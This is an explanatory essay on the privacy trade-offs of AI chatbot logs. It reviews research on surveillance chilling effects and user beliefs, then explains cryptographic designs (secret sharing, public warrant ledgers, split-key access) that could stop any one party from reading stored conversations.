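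The Google research also has problems. StatsChat's *Who's afraid of the NSA?* (2014) called a report that Americans had stopped searching for forbidden words "a wild exaggeration", and objected that other categories of search terms had fallen by a similar amount. The Signpost's *Recent research* (2017) notes that Penney considered Wikipedia's data better because Google Trends gives an index of searches rather than a count. Salzberg adds that the effect in one version of the Google paper shrank and was no longer statistically significant when Marthews and Tucker controlled for more factors.

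Still, a bombing in Boston would not explain why people abroad searched less for information about eating disorders. Together, the two studies make it likely that the disclosures had a small, temporary chilling effect, but they do not establish a permanent one.

### Reminders over six weeks

Festic and colleagues avoided the problem of news events by randomizing who was reminded of surveillance and when. Over six weeks in 2023, they sent 827 Swiss internet users 19 prompts, each with a notification and a news article on a sensitive subject. Each time, a participant had a 70% chance of getting a version that mentioned data collection.

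After reading about data collection, people felt 0.17 points less comfortable sharing opinions on a five-point scale. Their odds of feeling comfortable searching for information on the subject fell by 13%. If half would normally have felt comfortable searching, that drop would leave about 47%.

The articles may have done more than remind people of surveillance. One pair covered a new abortion ban and women deleting period-tracking apps because of such bans, and the two stories could make readers cautious for different reasons. The reminders increased people's sense of being watched by only 0.04 points, about a quarter of their effect on sharing opinions. That sense was already high, at about 3.7 out of 5.

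People who happened to receive more reminders were not consistently less comfortable over the whole six weeks. The chilling effect may therefore occur mostly when something reminds people of surveillance. A chatbot user might type freely for months under a retention policy she has never read, then hold back after seeing a headline about a court order.

### What chatbot users think happens to their chats

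Many users do not know which privacy rules cover their chatbot conversations. *Exploring User Security and Privacy Attitudes and Concerns* (2025) interviewed 21 Americans who used general chatbots for emotional support. Some wrongly believed that HIPAA protected these conversations as it would a therapy session. They may speak freely only because of this mistake, and could be badly hurt when they discover it.

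*Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (2025) surveyed ChatGPT users about hypothetical cases in which someone shared chat data. Consent and the removal of identifying details affected their judgments. The recipient of the data and the topic of the chats (health, work or legal advice) made no statistically significant difference. This suggests that people care about safeguards, although the estimates were too imprecise to rule out a real difference between topics.

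The same survey gives reason to doubt self-reports. Its participants reported much less sexual roleplay than researchers have found in chat logs. People who hide such conversations in a survey may also misreport what they hide from a chatbot.

### Storage, software and human readers

None of this evidence isolates the effect of an access rule. Neither the two chatbot studies nor the experiments that Festic and colleagues review compared people who knew only that a company stored their chats with people who also knew that staff could read them. The 2013 disclosures revealed collection and government access at the same time.

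According to Penney's figures, visits to Wikipedia's terrorism articles kept falling until August 2014, even though judges had taken over approving phone record searches early that year. This is only weak evidence that access rules fail to reassure people, because the new rules did not cover internet surveillance and the growth in phone use may explain the decline.

Medicine offers better evidence that promising confidentiality can help. In a 1997 trial by Carol Ford and colleagues, published in *JAMA*, 562 Californian teenagers listened to a recording of a doctor's appointment. The doctor would learn the patient's secrets in every version, but promised confidentiality only in some. The promise raised the share of teenagers willing to discuss sex, drugs or mental health from 39% to 46.5%, and the share willing to seek care in future from 53% to 67%.

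When the doctor guaranteed complete confidentiality, 72% of respondents said they would return, compared with 62% when the doctor explained its limits. An AI company can honestly promise only limited confidentiality, since software may flag a chat and a court may demand it. Users also have less reason to believe a company than a doctor, particularly if the company has changed its published grounds for reading chats within weeks.

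People seem to fear software less than human readers. Gale Lucas and colleagues reported in 2014 that adults talking to an on-screen interviewer were less afraid to disclose things if they believed a computer, rather than a person, controlled it. Marthews and Tucker, in *The impact of online surveillance on behavior* (2017), describe a similar argument that a driver may panic at the sight of a police car but ignore a programme that watches everyone, because the police car seems interested in that driver. They conclude that mass surveillance still chills people's behaviour, even if each person attracts less attention.

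Software that can alert a reviewer may feel more like being watched by the police. OpenAI refers very few users to the police, but Penney (2017), in *Internet surveillance, regulation, and chilling effects online*, found that people can hold back when someone else in their social network faces legal action. A news story about one arrested user could therefore make many others hold back.

AI companies could settle much of this with an experiment. Before a sensitive conversation, a company could randomly show users one of four accurate notices: that it stores chats, that software screens them, that staff can read some of them, or how it restricts staff access. It could then count how many people still ask their question, without keeping extra copies of the questions. To reliably detect a fall from 50% to 45%, it would need about 1,560 people in each group, which is a lot for a university but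 a small number for ChatGPT.

### Unasked questions and deterred attackers

Even a small chilling effect could do serious harm. Suppose 100 million people have a sensitive medical, legal or mental health question in a year, and 2% of them don't ask a chatbot because it stores what they write. If not asking leads to serious harm in one in 10,000 of those two million cases, 200 people are harmed. A woman caring for her mother might guess which pills are safe together, and a new mother frightened by unwanted thoughts might tell nobody.

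Developers do want some questions to go unasked, however. Someone planning a poisoning may not ask Claude about doses if he knows that Anthropic keeps flagged text for two years. In the earlier example with a billion chatbot users, 1,000 were planning violence. If each would have seriously hurt one person, logging would have to deter 200 of them to prevent as much harm as the unasked questions caused. These figures are all assumptions, and logging could easily prevent more harm than it causes if a single deterred attacker would have killed thousands with a biological weapon.

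Patients and attackers can also go elsewhere. Penney could not tell whether people who avoided Wikipedia read the same information on another site, and a patient who avoids a chatbot may ask a doctor, who would often give a better answer. An attacker can switch to a downloaded model and has a stronger reason to make that effort than someone with an embarrassing symptom, so logging may deter the patient more than the attacker. Anthropic's publicly disclosed monitoring did not deter the extortionists or the hacktivist in its threat reports.

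It is also sometimes sensible for people to stay silent. After the *Heppner* ruling, a company that reassured defendants by telling them about its strict rules for staff could encourage them to create evidence against themselves.

*Exploring User Security and Privacy Attitudes and Concerns* recommends protecting privacy by default and letting users opt in to longer storage. For health and mental health questions, a company could delete unflagged chats within days while still screening them live. Attackers would try to pass as patients, which would be easy for a poisoner asking about heart pills but much harder for someone building malware. The company could therefore keep records of coding and agent work longer than health chats.

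## Designs in which no one can open a record alone

Chatbot users have to trust what the company says about who can read their conversations. The company writes the access rule, runs the software that applies it and holds the decryption key, so it can change the rule or ignore it. Cryptography can make decryption require an access warrant, so that anyone who skips the approval sees only encrypted text.

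*Separating Disclosure from Authorization* (2026), which describes a system for controlling business agents, points out that whoever holds the key to an encrypted audit log can still read it, and that the key holder is the organization under audit. To prevent anyone from opening a record alone, a company can encrypt each conversation as soon as the model has answered, split the key among several holders and delete the original key. The holders might be the company's safety team, its privacy officer and an outside body.

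### Splitting the number 7

The cryptographer Adi Shamir published a way to do this, called secret sharing, in 1979. Suppose the key is the number 7, and any two of the three holders should be able to recover it. The software picks a random slope, here 3, and uses the line 7 + 3x. It calculates modulo 11, so it counts from 0 to 10 and then starts again at 0.

The safety team receives the point (1, 10). At x = 2 the line reaches 13, which becomes 2 on this clock, so the privacy officer receives (2, 2). At x = 3 it reaches 16, which becomes 5, so the outside body receives (3, 5). Two points determine a line, and the secret is the line's value at x = 0.

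| Holders | Slope | Secret |
|---|---|---|
| Safety team and privacy officer | 2 − 10 = −8, which is 3 | 10 − 3 = 7 |
| Privacy officer and outside body | 5 − 2 = 3 | 2 − (2 × 3) = −4, which is 7 |
| Safety team and outside body | (5 − 10) ÷ 2 = −5 ÷ 2, or 6 ÷ 2 = 3 | 10 − 3 = 7 |

The safety team can tell from its share only that the line passes through 10 at x = 1. If the secret were 0, the slope would be 10, and if it were 4, the slope would be 6. Each of the eleven possible secrets fits exactly one slope, and the software chose the slope at random, so all eleven remain equally likely. A faster computer would not help, because the share contains no information about the secret. Real systems use the same method with numbers hundreds of bits long.

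However, two of these three holders work for the company, so they could open any record without the outside body. The software can prevent this by writing 7 as a random sum, such as 4 + 3. It gives the 4 to the outside body and the 3 to both the safety team and the privacy officer. Either the team or the officer can then open a record with the outside body, but they can't open one together without it.

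Anyone who puts the shares together also learns the key and could keep a copy. Threshold encryption avoids this by letting each holder carry out part of the decryption without revealing their share. The US agency NIST is working on standards for such methods, though Brzuska, Klooß and Woo (2025) note that cryptographers still define the security of these methods in different ways.

If every holder must take part, one lost key can make a record impossible to open. Schneier (2025), in *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key*, describes how the International Association for Cryptologic Research had to void its own election because counting the votes required keys from all three trustees and one had lost his. The association decided to rerun the election with a rule requiring only two of the three keys. If each holder has a 5% chance of losing a key, a three-of-three system fails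 about 14% of the time and a two-of-three system only 0.7%. But if each holder also has a 5% chance of being corrupt, switching to two-of-three raises the chance that corrupt holders can open a record by themselves from about 0.01% to 0.7%.

### A public record of sealed court orders

A split key controls who can open a record, but the public also needs a way to know how often the holders use it. US courts have a similar problem with the orders that let police obtain someone's emails from a technology company. Judges often seal these orders so the suspect doesn't find out, then forget to unseal them. In 2016 police arrested a Brooklyn prosecutor accused of forging judges' signatures to wiretap a love interest for about a year.

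*Practical Accountability of Secret Processes* (Frankle, Park and colleagues, 2018) describes a public ledger for sealed court orders. Participants can add entries, but nobody can remove them. A judge who signs an order posts the date when the seal expires and a commitment, a fingerprint computed from the order and a long random string. The commitment proves that an order exists without revealing it. Without the random string, a suspect could guess the order's wording and check whether the fingerprint matches. When the seal expires, the judge can publish the order and the string, and anyone can confirm that the order has not changed.

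The police then post a commitment to their request, along with a zero-knowledge argument, which proves a statement without revealing anything else. They could use it to prove that the email address in the request is the one the judge approved. If linking the request to a particular order would reveal too much, the police can prove that the request matches one of 1,000 orders without showing which. The company posts a similar proof about the data it hands over. The Brooklyn prosecutor could not have produced a valid proof, because no judge had posted a commitment to his forged orders.

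The design also produces national totals without collecting each judge's figures in one place. Suppose one judge has issued five orders and splits that number into 8, sent to one appeals court, and −3, sent to another. A second judge has issued two orders and sends −6 to the first court and 8 to the second. The first court adds its numbers and gets 2, the second gets 5, and together they announce a total of seven orders. Neither court knows how many orders either judge issued. The real design uses random shares and twelve appeals courts, and the judges' figures stay secret unless all twelve courts are compromised.

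None of this prevents anyone from reading data. If the police and the company agree to leave a search off the ledger, the public cannot detect it. Frankle and colleagues rely on a judge to notice the missing entries when the evidence reaches court. An AI company's safety team and its log store belong to the same organization, and most of what reviewers read will never reach a court. The ledger would therefore do little for chatbot users unless the company also needed an outsider's share to decrypt anything.

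### Warrants that work only after publication

*Abuse Resistant Law Enforcement Access Systems* (Green, Kaptchuk and Van Laer, 2021) describes a system for encrypted messaging in which police can decrypt messages only after a judge approves a warrant and they activate it. To activate it, they must publish limited information about the warrant and a proof that it obeys a policy fixed in advance, such as a cap on the number of targets. In *Abuse-Resistant Government Backdoors*, a plain-language account, Kaptchuk says the mathematics should make the key unusable if the warrant breaks the policy or the audit trail is missing.

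One version covers only messages sent after the police activate a warrant. The sender's phone encrypts each message twice, once for the recipient and once for the police. The police copy reveals the message if an active warrant covers it and reveals nothing otherwise. Even if the police and the judge are both corrupt, they cannot read a message without leaving a public trace.

AI companies would more often need the other version, which covers messages sent before anyone suspected the sender. It requires extractable witness encryption, which locks a message so that only someone who can prove a particular fact can open it. Here, they would have to prove that a valid warrant exists and that the police have published the required information about it. Cryptographers think a general form of this encryption is unlikely to exist. Green and colleagues also prove that any system meeting their definition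 for past messages would provide a specialized form of it, so no other design that meets the definition can avoid the problem.

| Design | What it guarantees | What it assumes | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frankle and colleagues | Logged police requests match judges' orders, and totals are accurate | Judges follow the procedure, and police and companies do not collude | Proofs take seconds to minutes to make and under half a second to check; adding up 1,000 judges' figures takes under 20 seconds |
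| Green and colleagues, future messages | Police can decrypt only after activating a permitted warrant in public | A reliable ledger, an honest setup and regular updates to users' phones | Two encrypted copies of each message, and a proof that they match |
| Green and colleagues, past messages | The same, for messages sent before the warrant | All of this except the updates, plus extractable witness encryption | Impractical with known techniques |

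The running times come from tests with random data on a single 16-core computer. Green and colleagues studied whether such systems are possible but do not propose deploying theirs.

Designing access to past messages is very hard if no group is to be trusted with a key that opens everything. Engineers can already build a system that splits such a key among several people, but a company that uses one accepts the risk that enough key holders acting together could open old records without leaving a trace.

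### The heart-pill question under a split key

Suppose the company that stored the woman's question about heart pills used a split key and required the outside body's share to open any record. Its software screens the question while the model answers it, flags a possible poisoning and encrypts the conversation with a key unique to that conversation. Storing separate shares for a billion chats would be unwieldy, so the software encrypts each day's conversation keys with one joint key, and the holders store only their shares of the joint key.

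A reviewer asks to open the conversation, citing the flag and giving a reason. The system posts a commitment to the request on a public ledger. The privacy officer checks that the flag existed before the reviewer asked and that the reviewer is assigned to the case. The outside body decides whether the flag justifies reading the text. If both approve, they use their shares to unlock that conversation's key. The reviewer finds that the woman is sorting her mother's pillbox and marks the flag as a mistake. Her other conversations stay encrypted because each has its own key.

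At the end of the month, the outside body publishes the number of requests, refusals and mistaken flags. Anyone can compare the number of requests with the number of entries on the ledger. According to *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?*, the public can currently see almost nothing of the criteria, volumes and error rates.

After 90 days, the company tells the woman when and why her chat was read, and gives the reader's role but not their name. An investigator with a real poisoning case could ask the outside body to delay the notice. The notice should then go out automatically unless someone renews the delay, because the courts' experience with sealed orders shows that people forget.

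When the retention period ends, the holders destroy their shares of that day's joint key. This makes every encrypted copy of that day's chats unreadable, including those in forgotten backups. The outside body can ensure this by destroying its own share, even if the company secretly keeps the others. The reviewer's decrypted copy has to be deleted separately.

### Collusion, emergencies and stolen shares

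The holders could conspire or approve everything. An outside body that depends on the company for income has a reason to approve requests. Green and colleagues mention an earlier design that chooses the holders at random, which makes it harder to know whom to bribe. If four of a company's 20 outside approvers are corrupt, and each request goes to three chosen at random who must all agree, the chance that all three are corrupt is one in 285. An insider who could keep resubmitting a request would have an even chance of success after about 200 attempts, so the public count has to include refusals.

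Approval also takes time. In the worked example for the Tumbler Ridge case, software flagged a million innocent people, or about 2,700 requests a day if spread over a year. A very large chatbot company would probably have to let reviewers see the flagged exchange under ordinary rules and require joint approval only for the rest of the account. In the example, about 10,800 people remained after the first human review, or 30 a day. At ten minutes each, checking them would take one person about a year of full-time work.

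If someone writes that he will attack a school this afternoon, waiting even an hour for the outside body may be too long. The company can suspend his account without reading more, but the police will need details. The outside body would therefore need staff on call day and night, or the company would need an emergency key ("break-glass" access). If one employee could use that key alone, it would defeat the purpose of splitting access, so using it should at least alert the outside body immediately.

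A thief who steals one share learns nothing, but might steal another a year later. To keep the two from revealing the secret, the holders can regularly switch to a new line with the same secret. If the new line is 7 + 5x, the shares become (1, 1), (2, 6) and (3, 0). Someone who combines the safety team's old share, (1, 10), with the privacy officer's new one, (2, 6), gets 3 instead of the secret, 7. This works only if the holders delete their old shares.

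### Court orders and screening software

A court can order everyone who holds part of the key to comply. Splitting the key would at least let the court hear from someone with no stake in the company's defence, and the holders could offer to open particular conversations instead of surrendering the joint key. But a judge who wants 20 million chats can order the holders to open them all. A holder in another country might delay this, though the judge could still penalize the company.

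A court order cannot recover the text once the holders have destroyed their shares, but a legal hold can forbid them from destroying the shares before then. Loeb & Loeb's *Defending Human Agency in the Age of Agentic AI* (2026) notes that the order in the *New York Times* case covered even chats that users had marked as temporary.

The hardest technical objection is that automated screening needs readable text. To spot an attack spread over 20 requests, software may have to reread the first when the twentieth arrives. If the software can decrypt old chats at any time, so can the people who control it. The company could keep only running scores in readable form, although these can miss some attacks, and ask the key holders to decrypt the text when a total looks suspicious. It could also use confidential computing and give the approved program its own share of the key.

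A newer approach is to compute on text while it stays encrypted. *When Safety Checks Become Privacy Risks* (2026) describes a system in which the user's side converts an agent's planned action and its context into a list of numbers and encrypts it. An outside service checks the encrypted numbers, and the user's side applies the decision. This suits a company that wants to stop its own agent from doing damage. It works much less well for an AI company looking for malicious users, because the suspect would control both the description of the action and the response to the warning.

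### The warning in *Keys Under Doormats*

Many security experts distrust any scheme that stores keys for later access. In *Keys under doormats* (2015), Abelson, Anderson and thirteen other computer scientists and security experts responded to demands from US and British leaders that police be able to read encrypted messages. They argued that such access would create a concentrated target for thieves and make systems more complex, and therefore less secure. It would also undo forward secrecy, the practice of deleting each key after use so that a later break-in cannot expose old messages.

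Abelson and colleagues could point to real cases, such as the one at Vodafone Greece, where unknown people used a wiretapping function in the company's equipment to listen to about 100 senior officials, including the prime minister, for ten months between 2004 and 2005. They considered splitting keys normal practice for extremely valuable secrets, but thought the police's demand for rapid access would make it impractical. An AI company that promised investigators instant access at any hour would face the same problem.

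Abelson and colleagues' main argument against giving the police a key to encrypted messages does not apply to logs a company can already read. When only the two people in a conversation can read a message, a police key adds a reader and a new way to steal the message. OpenAI already holds the text of ordinary ChatGPT conversations and the means to decrypt it, so splitting the key would take access away from people who now have it. Abelson and colleagues also observe that many companies store spare keys to their own data, and that this works tolerably well within one company or a well-regulated industry in one country.

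The warning does apply if a company uses a split key to justify storing chats it would otherwise have deleted or been unable to read. Such a store would create a new risk for customers with zero data retention, however carefully the company divided the key.

### Proposals for AI logs

Researchers have begun to apply these ideas to AI records. *TRUST* (2026) divides a model's reasoning into steps and encrypts each with a different key. An auditor receives the keys to one step and the steps immediately before it, and the system distributes keys so that a small group of participants cannot obtain them by colluding. This is meant to stop auditors from stealing the developer's proprietary reasoning. The design would protect users less well, because an auditor could still see a diagnosis that appeared in the assigned step. An auditor might also miss misuse that is visible only across the whole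 record.

*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) describes a prototype that encrypts the details of each agent action separately, so that an operator can show an auditor just three events out of a thousand. The prototype adds about 48 millionths of a second and 512 bytes per event, and posting fingerprints of 100,000 events to a public blockchain costs $2.30. The prototype doesn't record the chain of thought, partly for privacy, although the chain of thought was some of the best evidence in the July break-in. The operator alone holds the master secret and decides what to release. Splitting that secret would stop the operator from opening records alone. Anyone who obtains the key to a batch, for example through a subpoena, can read every event in it.

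*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes another design, which anchors agents' records to a shared ledger so that no single organization has custody of them. It adds that rules limiting access to particular purposes need more work when an investigation involves several organizations' agents.

No AI developer appears to split the key to its users' logs with an outside body, although companies seldom publish full details of how they manage keys. Incognito Chat, which Meta announced in May 2026, instead limits Meta's access through its technical design, according to *The Day the Provider*. Customer-managed keys are closer to a split key, but they are for businesses, not people with personal accounts.

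A developer could start by requiring a second approval to open the flagged conversations it keeps for months or years. Anthropic's two-year store of flagged chats, for example, must be much smaller than its full collection, and software has already screened everything in it. Few requests to reread a year-old conversation would be too urgent to wait for a second approval.
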